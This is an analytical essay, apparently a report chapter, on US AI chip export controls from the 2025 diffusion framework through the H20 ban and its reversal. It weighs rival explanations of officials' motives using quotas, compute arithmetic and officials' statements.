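An exception let buyers from 18 allies obtain chips without an individual licence. Twelve were in Europe: Britain, Ireland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Belgium, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden, Denmark and Finland. The other six were Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Each buyer had to certify that it would not pass the chips to a company outside the group, or rent them to one for training the largest models. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What to Know About the New U.S. AI Diffusion Policy* attributes the exception to the low risk of theft and diversion in these countries. BIS also wanted countries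 whose companies would use AI in ways that served American and allied security, so good customs enforcement alone did not qualify a country.

BIS kept its presumption of denial for Macau and the countries under US arms embargoes. The law firm Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* lists 22 of these countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

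All other countries fell into a middle group, which the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a research institute, describes as the vast majority of the world. It included European Union members such as Poland and Portugal. Companies there could still buy advanced chips, but only up to a limit.

### The quotas

BIS gave each country in the middle group 790 million TPP for the whole period from 2025 to 2027. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the quota was worth

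790,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = 50,000 chips

A fact sheet, the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), also puts the quota at 50,000 "advanced GPUs". It doesn't name the chip, but the rule's other limits give matching results when divided by 15,800, so the drafters almost certainly counted in H100s:

| Limit | TPP | TPP ÷ 15,800 | White House figure |
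|---|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26,900,000 | 1,703 | 1,700 |
| Country quota, 2025–2027 | 790,000,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Country quota after a security agreement | 1,580,000,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Approved national operator, 2027 | 5,064,000,000 | 320,506 | 320,000 |

BIS set each country's quota in total processing performance (TPP), so a quota that covered 50,000 H100s would cover only 25,000 chips that were twice as fast. BIS would approve licences by default until a country reached its quota and refuse them afterwards. Chips stopped counting towards the quota if they broke or their owner sold them. A government could double its country's quota by giving Washington assurances about protecting the chips.

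Small orders needed no licence and did not count towards the quota. A buyer could receive about 1,700 H100s a year this way if it bought them directly from the exporter, not through a distributor. BIS set this limit "well below the amount necessary to train the most advanced AI models".

If 50,000 H100s never had to wait for data, they would perform 10^26 operations in about 23 days. A single company holding the entire quota could therefore have trained a very large model by the standards of early 2025. In practice, many buyers would have shared the chips, and BIS expected the quota to support models "short of the frontier".

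### Approved data centre operators

An operator that wanted more could ask BIS to approve it in advance as a validated end user. Companies from the United States and the 18 allies could get "universal" status, which let them build data centres in any country outside the embargoed group without further licences. In return, they had to keep at least 75 per cent of their advanced computing power in the United States and the 18 allies, and could put no more than 7 per cent in any other single country. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States.

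An American cloud company with the equivalent of a million H100s had to keep at least 500,000 of them in the United States. It could put up to 250,000 in the middle group of countries, but no more than 70,000 in any one country, such as the United Arab Emirates. That was still more than the 50,000 available to all ordinary buyers in that country combined, so the rule favoured countries renting from American cloud companies over owning the chips.

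A company from the middle group could apply for "national" status, which covered one country at a time. Its limit was set to rise from 633 million TPP (about 40,000 H100s) in early 2025 to 5.064 billion (about 320,000) in 2027. These chips did not count towards the country quota, and several approved companies could operate in the same country.

BIS said it had set these limits "approximately 12 months, or one generation" behind the clusters it thought the most advanced models would need. If each limit equals the size of the leading clusters a year earlier, BIS expected those clusters to grow from about 120,000 H100s in early 2025 to about 320,000 in early 2026. It was planning for very fast growth in chips, but the schedule doesn't show what it expected the resulting models to be able to do.

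Approved operators had to report their chips twice a year, keep their server rooms windowless and have either guards on patrol around the clock or an alarm system with a 15-minute response. Applicants for national status also had to explain how they would prove that chips had not left the country, for instance by timing signals to nearby secure servers. Operators had to stop depending on advanced Chinese chips, which would have kept Huawei out of many of the world's largest data centres.

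BIS also required the operators to get permission before using the computers to train a closed model with more than 10^26 operations outside the United States and the 18 allies, or to train one anywhere as a service for a company from outside those countries. They could still run such models for customers and adjust them with up to a quarter of the original training computation.

### The control on model weights

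The rule required a licence to export the unpublished weights of models trained with 10^26 operations or more. By default, BIS would refuse applications for users from outside the United States and the 18 allies. BIS also extended the foreign direct product rule to weights, so a model trained in Brazil on American-designed chips would come under American law.

BIS wanted to control model weights because a thief can copy them instantly and anyone who has them can more easily remove the model's safeguards. It gave the example of a terrorist organisation that, once it obtained an advanced model, would have the model's full abilities permanently. BIS thought it pointless to control models below the threshold because they were already stored around the world. It expected the next generation, trained with about 10^26 operations, to make dangerous activities significantly easier.

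American and allied companies could still store their model weights in most countries if they met security standards by January 2026. One standard required operators to put a narrow interface, which they had thoroughly checked, in front of any connection fast enough to copy the whole model within six months. For a one-terabyte model, that means any connection faster than about 63 kilobytes a second.

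The control did not apply to published weights, or to closed models less capable than the best published one. If matching the best published model took 3 × 10^26 operations, closed models trained with fewer operations than that would need no licence, even if they used more than 10^26. A Chinese developer could therefore have loosened the control by publishing a good enough model. BIS also put no new limits on using American models over the internet, since those customers never receive the weights.

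### Stated aims and private beliefs

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said one aim was to stop chips from being diverted to China. It cited reports that Chinese companies had bought controlled chips through subsidiaries in countries where no licence was required. The other main aim was to control where the largest training runs took place. In BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), Sullivan said the rule "ensures frontier AI training infrastructure remains in the United States and closely allied countries".

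The public argument for that second aim was mostly about industry. In his final foreign policy speech, Biden warned against sending AI abroad "as we once did with computer chips", as quoted in the Lexington Institute's *Biden’s Parting Shot on AI*. But Sullivan also told reporters that the country should prepare for AI's abilities to rise rapidly, according to NTD's *Federal Government Announces New Export Restrictions on AI Tech* (2025).

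Five weeks before the rule came out, Ben Buchanan, then the White House special adviser on AI, described a shift towards general-purpose systems "without getting into the AGI discussion" in CSIS's *International AI Policy* (2024). Gregory Allen asked him why it mattered whether companies built data centres in the United States rather than in Canada or the United Arab Emirates. Buchanan answered that the United States had regretted letting chip manufacturing go overseas, but that some of the work would take place in allied countries and he didn't want to be totally protectionist. Allen also asked whether frontier AI had been on his mind when the administration wrote the 2022 controls. Buchanan pointed to his long-held view of computing power but would not speak for his colleagues.

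Sullivan went further in an interview three days before he left office, warning, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, that the next few years would determine whether AI led to catastrophe and whether China or America prevailed. This resembles the closing-window explanation, but the wording is Axios's. In the direct quotations, Sullivan talks about lethal weapons, lost jobs, misinformation and the power of private companies, and gives no date for AGI. Axios also summarised private conversations in which senior Biden officials said that every move was calculated to keep China from getting there first. Yet *Behind the Curtain* also predicted that other countries would match any huge advance soon afterwards. If officials believed this too, they had much less reason to think that being first would be decisive.

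Sullivan gave a more direct answer in the summer of 2025, when the host of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution asked how firmly he believed in AGI (*Jake Sullivan on Navigating AI Uncertainty and Managing Competition with China*). He said that transformative AI might arrive within a couple of years, and that he had taken this "very seriously" as national security adviser. He thought policy should treat it as "a distinct possibility", but he did not think it was certain by 2027, 2028 or even 2030, because very capable people disagreed about the timing. He also said he had trouble with abstractions such as AI that repeatedly improves itself.

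Of all the testimony from senior officials, this comes closest to the closing-window explanation, and it is in Sullivan's own words. But he gave the answer six months after leaving office, when forecasts that AGI would arrive soon had become more common. He had also read and widely shared *AI 2027*, a scenario of extremely rapid progress published in April 2025, too late to have influenced the rule. Still, his answer fits what he reportedly told Axios while in office. Sullivan seems to have considered near-term AGI a serious risk to plan for, which is weaker than expecting it but could still justify a costly precaution.

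### The objections

Nvidia called the rule "sweeping overreach", according to Defense One's *New AI-export rule aims to ease sales to allies, limit leaks to others* (2025). A few days earlier, Ned Finkle, an Nvidia vice president, had urged Biden not to pre-empt Trump with a policy that would "play into the hands of U.S. adversaries". He presumably meant that countries under a quota would turn to Chinese suppliers. That was a greater danger in 2027 than in 2025, since Chinese labs were themselves short of chips, but the quota covered all three years.

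Oracle, which rents out computing power, also opposed the rule, according to CIO Dive. Industry groups called the rule "underinformed" and said it would do American technological leadership more harm than good, according to Export Compliance Daily. Sullivan replied that agencies had met repeatedly over eight months and considered companies' views each time. Raimondo conceded that no rule was perfect and pointed to the 120-day comment period.

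The White House also argued that the overwhelming majority of orders were small enough to be exempt. That may be true, but the number of exempt orders is a poor measure of sales. If 99 customers order 100 chips each and one orders 100,000, the exemption covers 99 per cent of the orders but only 9 per cent of the chips. The companies that objected were worried about the large orders.

European Union officials complained that selling chips to EU members was an economic opportunity for the United States and "not a security risk", according to PBS's *White House holds news briefing as officials say Israel-Hamas ceasefire deal near*. The rule split the EU's single market. A German company could buy as many chips as it liked but had to promise not to pass them on to a Polish one. US officials explained why they trusted the 18 allies, but that is a weak answer to the complaint because it doesn't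 explain why they didn't trust Poland.

In *The Parting Blow*, the law firm ArentFox Schiff objected to giving India and the Solomon Islands the same quota, and predicted a "compliance nightmare". The quota was crude, but it understated what a large country could obtain. Three Indian operators could together have had almost a million H100s by 2027. They would first have needed BIS's approval and an arrangement between the Indian and American governments, so India's access would have depended on continued American goodwill.

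### Testing the motives

Of all the chip rules from 2022 to early 2025, this one fits the closing-window explanation best. BIS based its limits on the computing power needed for the largest models, whoever the buyer was, and tried to keep even friendly countries about a year behind. A year's delay in India could matter a great deal if the next few generations of models decided the outcome, but would matter little in a contest lasting decades. The rule also restricted rented computing, which BIS had left open in 2022 and 2023 as a substitute for buying chips, but only for training models above 10^26 operations.

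The technology-lead explanation does not easily account for the training ban. An official concerned only about China's armed forces would have little reason to stop an American company from training a model in a guarded data centre in Brazil. But safety concerns could explain the ban without reference to AGI. BIS argued that releasing AI to the world in stages would allow time to understand each generation's dangers and develop safeguards. Someone who thought the next models might help terrorists make biological weapons could want a year's delay without believing in a race that one country would win. Safety concerns account for the control on weights at least as well as the closing-window explanation does.

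Smuggling explains the worldwide licence requirement, the reporting duties and the exclusion of distributors, but not the rules on where companies could put their computers. An American company had to keep half its computing power in the United States, even though countries such as Japan and Norway were on the trusted list. The exemption for small orders also left room for smuggling. Thirty unrelated front companies could on paper have ordered a total of 51,000 H100s a year without a licence, although exporters had to notify BIS of these shipments. BIS based the size of the exemption on what it takes to train a leading model rather than on how many chips a smuggler would want.

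The rule would have given Washington leverage over the Gulf states, which wanted huge data centres and could get far more chips by accepting American terms. Sullivan told The Cognitive Revolution that he supported selling them chips but wanted a limit, so that the United States would not come to depend on the Middle East for computing as it once had for oil. The host suggested that AI might begin to improve itself in a huge Saudi data centre, outside American control. Sullivan agreed "very strongly" that the most advanced training should not take place in the Gulf, but did not adopt the host's reason.

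This only weakly supports the bargaining explanation. Most of what Washington asked for concerned the security of the chips. The White House did include clean energy among the policies that partner governments would align with its own, which looks more like an unrelated concession. But the Solomon Islands had the same quota as the Gulf states, and a government that wanted bargaining power over the Gulf in particular would have had little reason to treat them alike.

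The market-share explanation accounts for more of the rule than Nvidia's fierce opposition would suggest. The White House wanted the world's AI to run "on American rails", and the rule gave American cloud companies a route into countries where local buyers faced quotas. Sullivan told Axios that the investor Marc Andreessen had made much the same argument to him and that he thought it "a very fair point". This aim helps explain why the rule excluded Chinese chips from approved data centres, but not why it capped the share of their computing power that American companies could place abroad.

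Biden's officials were willing to anger Nvidia and much of Europe, which is one piece of evidence for the closing-window explanation. The timing weakens that evidence, because they would be gone before companies had to comply on 15 May, and an outgoing government can be stricter than one that has to deal with the consequences. The Washington Times (2025) judged that Biden's team wanted to force its successors to work from its blueprint. Two days before the deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would drop the rule, so companies never had to comply.

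However, eight months of meetings would mean that the work began around May 2024, when Biden was still running for re-election, so the officials involved had to consider that they might have to enforce the rule themselves. Sullivan has also said that his team expected its successors to keep the export controls. Both points suggest that the basic design was sincere, though the limits may have become stricter after the election.

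BIS's decision to leave the H20 unrestricted is the hardest thing to reconcile with a closing window. The chip fell below all the new rule's limits, so Nvidia could keep selling it to China in any quantity, while Poland had a quota for better chips. BIS even told its reviewers to check whether the less powerful chips that needed only a notice had a memory bandwidth above 1,000 gigabytes a second. The H20 had four times that bandwidth and didn't need even a notice.

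## The H20 ban and the end of the diffusion framework, April and May 2025

On 9 April 2025, less than three months after taking office, the Trump administration greatly tightened its controls on China by stopping sales of the H20. On 13 May it announced that it would drop the diffusion framework, a much looser policy toward almost every other country.

### The argument over DeepSeek

On 20 January, the day of Trump's inauguration, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to OpenAI's best public model at mathematics and programming. DeepSeek said it had trained V3, the model R1 was built on, on about 2,000 H800s, the version of the H100 that Nvidia had slowed down for China.

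Critics of the controls saw this as proof of failure. The restrictions were supposed to keep Chinese labs away from the frontier, and one lab had nearly reached it with second-best chips. Scarcity may even have helped by forcing engineers to use their chips more efficiently. If so, tighter limits would lead to more gains in efficiency and also send more customers to Huawei.

Supporters of the controls replied that DeepSeek had benefited from gaps in them. The H800 had been legal to sell for much of 2023, and the H20, which DeepSeek also had, was still legal (Feng and Allyn, 2025, *Trump administration backs off Nvidia's 'H20' chip crackdown after Mar-a-Lago dinner*). R1 was therefore poor evidence of what a stricter limit would do. In his essay on DeepSeek, Amodei added that labs spend the savings from more efficient methods on training better models, so those methods don't make chips less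 valuable.

Suppose an American lab can spend 10^26 operations on a model and a Chinese lab 10^25, and someone finds a method that needs only a tenth of the operations. The Chinese lab can now match the American lab's old model. But the American lab can use the method too, and its next model gets the equivalent of 10^27 operations under the old method, so the gap is still tenfold. The new method would therefore defeat controls meant to keep China below a fixed level of ability, but controls meant to keep the United States ahead would work as well as before. Sullivan had defined the aim as keeping a lead, which helps explain why he thought DeepSeek had strengthened the case for controls.

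In February, Senators Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, jointly called for controls on the H20. One group argued that some Chinese buyers were already breaking the rules, which would make enforcement part of the problem. Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China* quotes the group's claim that DeepSeek's V3 supercomputer likely breached the 2022 supercomputer limit and that a Tencent facility with H20s very likely did.

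### The dinner and the ban

On Friday 4 April Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, attended a $1 million-a-head dinner at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's club in Florida. Officials had been working on H20 controls for months and were ready to issue them as soon as the following week. The White House put the plan on hold after the dinner, two unnamed sources told Feng and Allyn. One said Nvidia had promised new investment in American AI data centres. It is unclear whether Huang spoke to Trump at the dinner.

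The story appeared on 9 April. According to Nvidia's *Form 8-K* (2025), the government told the company the same day that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, and added on 14 April that the requirement would last indefinitely. Either the White House had changed its mind twice in a few days or the sources were out of date. Another source blamed earlier delays partly on a staff shortage at BIS, which had lost several senior people in February. The shortage could explain why the plan took months, but not why the reprieve lasted less than a week.

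The government said it wanted to keep the chips out of Chinese supercomputers. Unlike the 2022 supercomputer limit, the new requirement applied whether or not the seller knew where the chip would end up. It also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, link speed or a combination of the two. BIS had left both features out of its 2023 limits. These features made the H20 good at running large models, so the drafters probably had AI in mind, although the stated reason would fit a concern about weapons design just as well.

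Nvidia warned investors of charges of up to $5.5 billion, mainly for H20s and components that it had made or ordered and might not be able to sell. The final charge was $4.5 billion. Nvidia (2025) also reported lost sales. It had sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter before the requirement but could not ship another $2.5 billion, and it expected to lose about $8 billion of sales in the next quarter. Its revenue forecast for the next quarter was $45 billion after that loss, so on these figures the ban would reduce its revenue by about 15 per cent.

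Chinese companies had expected the controls. They bought $16 billion worth of H20s in the first three months of the year, according to a report in The Information cited by Feng and Allyn. The H20 sales that Nvidia completed, had blocked and expected to lose add up to $15.1 billion, so much of the $16 billion was probably undelivered orders. If so, the ban came in time to stop most of the stockpiling. At the early price of about $12,000 a chip, the $10.5 billion in lost sales equals about 875,000 H20s.

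### Dropping the framework

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) gave two main reasons for abandoning the framework. It would have "stifled American innovation" with burdensome requirements, and it would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them "second-tier status". Jeffery Kessler, the new head of BIS, told enforcement officials not to apply the framework. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* quotes BIS as promising a "much simpler rule".

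Nvidia, Oracle and European officials had raised these objections in January. BIS did not address its earlier argument that the most advanced training should stay in the United States and allied countries, or its warning that thieves might steal the weights of dangerous models. It also did not claim that these risks had fallen.

Dropping the framework also removed its restriction on renting out computing power to train the largest models. The National Law Review criticised BIS for discarding the framework before it had a replacement, and concluded that formal repeal would leave no American export control on cloud computing. BIS did issue a policy statement warning that shipments of chips to a data centre might need a licence if the operator used them to train models for Chinese companies, according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier. But BIS had held since 2009 that renting out computing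 power was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, so a data centre that already had its chips could generally keep renting them to Chinese customers.

### The warning about Huawei's chips

On the same day, BIS warned companies everywhere against using Huawei's Ascend AI chips. It relied on General Prohibition 10, which forbids anyone to buy, use, finance or service an item subject to US export law if they know it is connected with a violation. BIS's *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025) names three chips, the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D.

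If a Malaysian cloud company buys Huawei's 910Cs, the foreign direct product rule probably applies to the chips, even though neither company is American. Huawei would have needed a licence to send its design to the factory, and the factory would have needed one to send back the finished chips. BIS presumed that nobody had these licences. The Malaysian company could therefore break American law just by switching the chips on, and the penalties include prison, fines and loss of access to American exports. By naming the chips publicly, BIS also made it harder for buyers to plead ignorance. It made an exception for people who buy a chip only to test it or take it apart.

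Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025) reported that BIS originally announced that using Ascend chips anywhere in the world would violate export controls. The current announcement refers only to "the risks of using" Chinese chips, and Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) notes that BIS had published an updated version by 16 May. Washington and Beijing had announced a 90-day tariff truce on 12 May, so BIS may have softened the wording to protect the truce. But the guidance, dated 13 May, also describes a risk of violation, so BIS may have been correcting an announcement that overstated the guidance.

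### Still on the books

Chris McGuire said in 2026 that the framework was unenforced, unreplaced and still on the books, which was true until 19 November 2026. An agency can't repeal a regulation with a press release, and the Commerce Department told GAO that it had only begun the repeal process. In *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security*, a decision of 12 May 2026, GAO found no sign that Commerce had taken any of the formal steps. It also ruled that the blanket refusal to enforce the framework was itself a rule, which Commerce should have submitted to Congress, rejecting Commerce's argument that it was only telling the public how it would use its discretion.

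BIS sent a replacement for the diffusion framework to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it on 13 March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). In November, BIS removed most of the framework, including the control on model weights. It kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips and an exception for chip manufacturing, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

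The eighteen months in between were awkward for exporters. Export Compliance Daily's *State of BIS AI Chip Controls Is Incredibly Unclear Industry Officials Say* (2025) quotes Felice Laird, a consultant and former Commerce official, telling a BIS advisory committee, "It's really scary to me. Either fix it or don't." She would have advised clients to follow the rule as published. The law firm Pillsbury pointed out that the government has five years to bring a case. A company that relied on the press release in June 2025 could therefore, in theory, face a case from a less friendly administration in 2029.

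The confusion even affected the controls on China. The framework had moved an older requirement, which covered Chinese companies' purchases outside China, to a different part of the regulations. After BIS stopped enforcing the framework, exporters asked whether the older requirement still applied, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). On 31 May 2026, more than a year later, BIS confirmed that it did, in guidance summarised by Greenberg Traurig. A government in a hurry to keep chips from Chinese labs would probably have answered sooner.

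### The Gulf deals

In the week that BIS announced the end of the framework, Trump visited the Gulf and announced AI deals with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. By the end of May, Nvidia had announced a partnership with the Saudi AI company Humain to build data centres in the country. It had also unveiled Stargate UAE, a computing cluster in Abu Dhabi planned with the Emirati company G42, OpenAI, Oracle, SoftBank and Cisco.

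The framework would not have ruled out large data centres in the Gulf, but their operators would have needed permission to train the largest closed models there. Without the framework, any such limit depended on the terms of each deal.

Sullivan, who had worked with the Emirati leadership on its AI plans while in office, told The Cognitive Revolution that summer that the deals were mere "announcements" whose effect would depend on the details. He did not object to selling chips to the Gulf, but he opposed placing leading training runs there "or in a lot of other countries too". He acknowledged that training at home would require more electricity. If American labs can't get enough power, keeping the training in the country means slower progress, which is a serious drawback for anyone who thinks the race is close.

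### Strict with China, loose with everyone else

The technology-lead explanation best fits the five weeks as a whole, because under it China is the danger and most other countries are customers. It fits less well with rented computing, which Chinese companies with military ties could use as easily as anyone else.

The H20 ban is the best evidence from the administration's first months that it saw a closing window in the race for AGI. The ban cut off chips that Chinese labs could install at once, which Biden's officials had declined to do for more than a year, and it cost Nvidia billions of dollars. An official who expected AGI soon might also have welcomed the Gulf deals, since Gulf money and electricity could help American labs move faster. But that official would be unlikely to have dropped the control on model weights without replacing it, or to have left Chinese labs free to rent the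 chips they could no longer buy.

The timing of the ban suggests that it was meant for bargaining. On 9 April Trump also raised tariffs on Chinese goods to 125 per cent while pausing many of his new tariffs on other countries, and a government in a trade war gains from having another restriction to trade away. But officials had prepared the ban for months and offered China no terms for lifting it. The administration let H20 sales resume that summer, though this doesn't prove that it had planned the concession in April. If the story about the dinner is right, the White House was already willing to give up the control in return for investment at home, and China would have got the chips without giving anything in return. The administration may have wanted similar bargains with friendly countries. The replacement that BIS withdrew in March 2026 would have required investment from foreign companies,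 according to Tom's Hardware, and fixed quotas would have left less room for such deals.

A wish to protect American sales explains most of what happened in May, but it can't explain the H20 ban, which left Nvidia's Chinese customers to Huawei. The Ascend guidance, which discouraged foreign buyers, fits this motive especially well. Chinese labs were short of chips, and every Ascend that Huawei sold to a Malaysian data centre left one fewer for them. An official who mainly wanted to limit China's computing power therefore had some reason to let Huawei export as many as it could. The guidance made more sense if the aim was to keep foreign buyers with Nvidia.

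## The H20 reversal of July and August 2025

On 14 July 2025 Nvidia announced it expected to sell the H20 in China again, three months after the Trump administration stopped the sales. In August Trump said the government would take 15 per cent of the revenue. Officials gave three reasons for the reversal: it was part of a deal over rare earths, the chip was too weak to matter, and selling it would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. The first reason does not fit the order of events well, and the second contradicts what two senior officials had said about the chip in June.

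### Tariffs, magnets and design software

In April the two countries raised tariffs on each other, to 145 per cent on Chinese goods and 125 per cent on American goods, according to NTD's *Nvidia's AI Chip Sales to China Tied to Rare Earths Trade Talks* (2025). China also restricted exports of seven rare earth metals and the magnets made from them. Gordon (2025) writes in *U.S.-China chip war* that exports stopped entirely when Beijing began demanding licences, and that industries in the United States and Europe froze. American carmakers and defence manufacturers were among those that needed the magnets.

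In May negotiators met in Geneva and cut the tariffs for 90 days, but the magnets came more slowly than Washington expected. Lee (2025), in *US seeks deal in London on China rare earth flows, Hassett says*, quotes Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, complaining that supplies had risen but not to the level he thought China had promised. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* attributes China's behaviour to BIS's warning about Huawei's Ascend chips. Rhodium places the warning after the June talks in London, but BIS issued it on 13 May, the day after the Geneva truce, so it could have contributed to the slowdown.

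Washington retaliated in late May, when BIS sent letters to individual companies restricting sales to China of chip design software, jet engine parts and other goods. The Wire China reports that the administration drafted the software restriction without involving BIS staff. Leaving them out would be strange if the control was meant to hold back China's chip industry for years, but less so if the aim was to have something to concede in June.

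The next talks opened in London on 9 June. That day Hassett said Washington would ease some controls as soon as it had a handshake on rare earths, according to Export Compliance Daily's *US Offers to Lift Some Chip Controls in Exchange for China Easing* (2025). He said this would cover "other semiconductors" but not the H20, whose release "would be a new thing". The negotiators announced a framework late on 10 June. The next day the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told a Senate subcommittee that there was "no quid pro quo in terms of chips for rare earths", as Export Compliance Daily's *US Not Easing Chip Export Controls to Get China’s Critical Minerals* (2025) reports. He cited the H20 restriction as proof that the administration was making it harder for China to get advanced chips.

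On 27 June China's commerce ministry said that it would approve eligible export applications and that the United States would lift "a series of restrictive measures" in return, according to Fortune (2025). Washington lifted the software restriction in early July, about five weeks after imposing it.

The software restriction fits the bargaining explanation almost perfectly. Rhodium calls such controls "transactional" and contrasts them with "foundational" ones, such as the limits on chipmaking tools, which are meant to hold back China's industry whatever happens in trade talks. The H20 ban is harder to classify.

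### Huang's meeting with Trump

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had responded to the April ban by lobbying intensely, according to Business Standard's *How Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang won over Trump*. He met Trump at the White House on 10 July, shortly before leaving for Beijing. The New York Times reported that Trump had decided to lift the ban by the end of the hour-long meeting. Two senior House Democrats, Raja Krishnamoorthi and Gregory Meeks, cited that report in a letter to the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, published by the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2025). They wrote that, if the report was right, Trump had made the decision without consulting the departments of Commerce, Defense, State and Energy.

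Four days after the meeting, Nvidia announced that it was applying for licences and that the government had assured the company it would grant them. On 15 July Lutnick told CNBC that American negotiators had promised the sales to China "in the magnets deal". Bessent, who had denied any such exchange five weeks earlier, now called the H20 "a negotiating chip that we used in Geneva and in London", according to SupplyChainBrain.

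### Did China ask for the H20, or pay for it?

China's commerce ministry contradicted them on 18 July. According to the translation in Pekingnology's *U.S. greenlighted H20 chips export on its own initiative, China says* (2025), the ministry said that in early July Washington had lifted the restrictions discussed in London, and had since "taken the initiative" to allow H20 sales. Trivium China, in *China denies asking for Nvidia H20 chip approval* (2025), interprets this as a claim that the decision was unilateral. Geopolitechs infers from the statement that the London deal covered chip design software, ethane and aircraft engines but not the H20.

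American officials defending an unpopular concession had reason to say they got something in return, and China had reason to say it owed nothing. But the ministry's account is more believable because it agrees with what Hassett and Bessent said in June, before there was a reversal to defend. American negotiators may have promised the H20 privately in London, but if they did, Bessent misled the Senate the next day.

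China had asked for looser chip controls in general, which the Japan Times calls one of Beijing's biggest requests of recent years. The only specific request to leak concerned high-bandwidth memory, which Chinese officials raised with experts in Washington, according to a Financial Times report carried by Deccan Herald. Preferring memory to H20s makes sense for a government trying to build its own industry, because Huawei can put imported memory on its Ascend chips and sell more of them, whereas H20s compete with Ascends.

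Lutnick said the US had released the H20 in return for magnets, but China had already agreed to supply those in exchange for the software and the other goods. The release may instead have been a gesture to keep the magnets coming, or to prepare for a meeting between Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping, that both sides expected in the autumn. A government could reasonably make concessions for a calmer relationship, but the calm did not last long. In early October China announced sweeping new controls on rare earths, as Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) notes.

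Bessent's remark also implied that the ban was already a bargaining tool when the administration imposed it in April. Rhodium points out that officials had never said so before July. In April, a Commerce spokesperson had justified the ban as a way to "safeguard our national and economic security", according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia AMD Face New Restrictions on Chip Exports to China* (2025). On 12 June, Meeks asked Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, whether he had approved any controls to strengthen the administration's hand in the trade talks. Kessler said no and told the committee that BIS based its controls on national security and foreign policy. Krishnamoorthi and Meeks concluded that the administration had misled Congress about either the purpose of the ban or the reason for ending it.

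Bessent was probably recasting the H20 controls as a trade measure after the fact, since officials had worked on them for months before the trade war. In support of his account, BIS had not turned its April letters to chipmakers into a published rule by late July, which left the restriction unusually easy to drop. But BIS was publishing little that summer, so the missing rule may only reflect a stalled agency.

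### "Fourth best"

Officials' descriptions of the H20 changed much faster than the chip did. Quartz quotes Lutnick's July description, OPB's *Trump says Nvidia will hand the U.S. 15% of its H20 chip* (2025) quotes Trump's, and Export Compliance Daily's *Bessent Nvidia AMD Chip Arrangement Could Be Beta Test* (2025) reports what Bessent said in August.

| Date in 2025 | Official | Description of the H20 |
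|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Hassett | One of Nvidia's "very, very high end" products |
| 11 June | Bessent | "very upper-end", but not the highest |
| 15 July | Lutnick | Nvidia's "fourth best" |
| 11 August | Trump | "obsolete" |
| 13 August | Bessent | No national security issue |

The chip had the same fast memory throughout and still outperformed an H100 at some of the work of running finished models. Nvidia's newer chips had pulled further ahead, so "fourth best" may have been accurate. In a letter to Lutnick published by the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2025), the committee's Republican chair, John Moolenaar, argued that the H20 should be compared with the chips China could make in quantity rather than with Nvidia's newer chips. By that standard the H20 was excellent. He added that about 4,550 H20s were enough to meet the legal definition of a supercomputer, and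 that the Chinese company Tencent had almost certainly used that many to train one of its models.

Twenty national security experts sent Lutnick their own protest on 28 July. They included Matt Pottinger, deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, and a former Pentagon official from the Obama years, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers, former officials press Commerce over NVIDIA’s chip sales to China* (2025). In the text published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), a group that campaigns on AI policy, the experts called the H20 "a potent accelerator of China's frontier AI capabilities" and described AI as a field that people increasingly see as decisive for leadership in this century. That description resembles the half of the closing-window explanation that concerns how much a lead matters, but it came from critics of the decision.

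### Two ways to set a limit

Lutnick also argued that Washington should sell China enough to get its developers "addicted to the American technology stack". He wanted to stay "one step ahead of what they can build" so that Chinese developers would keep buying. Rhodium saw this as a new approach to export controls. Biden's officials had tried to hold China's capabilities in place by keeping the limits fixed while American chips improved. Trump's officials seemed ready to raise the limit as Chinese chips improved, reasoning that a fixed limit would give Huawei the whole Chinese market once its chips surpassed that limit.

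Rhodium calls the second approach a "sliding scale" and describes it as a return to the policy before October 2022. It differs from that policy in one respect. The old rule kept China a couple of generations behind the best American chip, while Lutnick's would keep the permitted chip slightly ahead of the best Chinese one. Suppose the best American chip scores 100, the best Chinese chip scores 20, and each generation doubles the score. The highest score that an American company could sell to China would then be:

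| Rule | At the start | If American chips double | If Chinese chips double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen limit, set earlier at 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Two generations behind the best American chip | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| 10 per cent above the best Chinese chip | 22 | 22 | 44 |

Lutnick's rule sets the limit without regard to how good American chips are. If Chinese designers catch up quickly, Washington has to raise the limit, even if that means allowing sales of chips close to America's best. Rhodium noted that this gives Beijing another reason to support its chipmakers, because each improvement in Chinese chips would loosen US controls.

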